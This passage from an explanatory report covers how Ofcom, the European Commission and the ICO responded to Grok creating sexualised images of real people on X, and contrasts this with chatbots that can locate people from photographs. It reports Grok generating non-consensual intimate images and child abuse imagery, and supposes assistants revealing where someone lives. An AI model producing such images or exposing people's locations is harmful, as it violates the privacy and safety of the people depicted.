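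Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. By 15 January, X had said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the change but continued its investigation. According to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*, X announced a block on such images in countries where they are illegal. X also limited the Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers, who are presumably easier to identify.

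X moved from warning users to changing its product in about two weeks. The investigation coincided with public anger and pressure from several governments, so its contribution is hard to judge. A legal ruling can't have caused the change, because there was still none months later. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that in October the regulator narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and was still gathering evidence. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

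The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its network. According to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*, the Commission had no direct power over AI systems like Grok at the time, so it acted through Grok's connection to X.

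Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse images as a low risk, but Grok users later made and shared at least 23,000 such images on X. Vergnolle wants the European Commission to stop platforms from choosing which of their connected services to assess. That would also matter for an assistant like Meta AI, which could reveal where someone lives by combining posts. The Commission's case was still undecided in early December.

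X and xAI shared an owner, but gaps remained between the laws that covered them. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could investigate X over images shared on the network, but not xAI over illegal images created by the separate Grok service. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, opened an investigation into both companies because data protection law covered the development of Grok as well as its use.

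Lawmakers then gave duties to more parties. Since 6 February, it has been illegal in the UK to create such images or ask for them. Under the EU ban that began on 2 December, providers may not put a system that makes such images on the market without adequate technical safeguards, and deployers may not use one to make them (European Parliament, *AI Act*). The Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta that day how they keep such apps off their platforms (Benton, 2026, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*).

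Nine of the biggest nudifier sites were still online the day the EU's ban started, according to Mantzarlis (2026) in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*. One day is too short to judge the ban, but these sites gave people alternatives even after X restricted Grok.

The Grok case is a poor comparison for location exposure, partly because Grok posted its images in public. Victims could see them, researchers could count them, and regulators could tell which company had made them. A chatbot that locates a balcony gives its answer to one person in private, so its developer is unlikely to face the same sudden pressure.

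The law can also ban a sexualised image of someone who never agreed to it, whatever its maker intended, and X could block such images with little disruption to honest users. Neither is true of accurate answers about a photograph's location.
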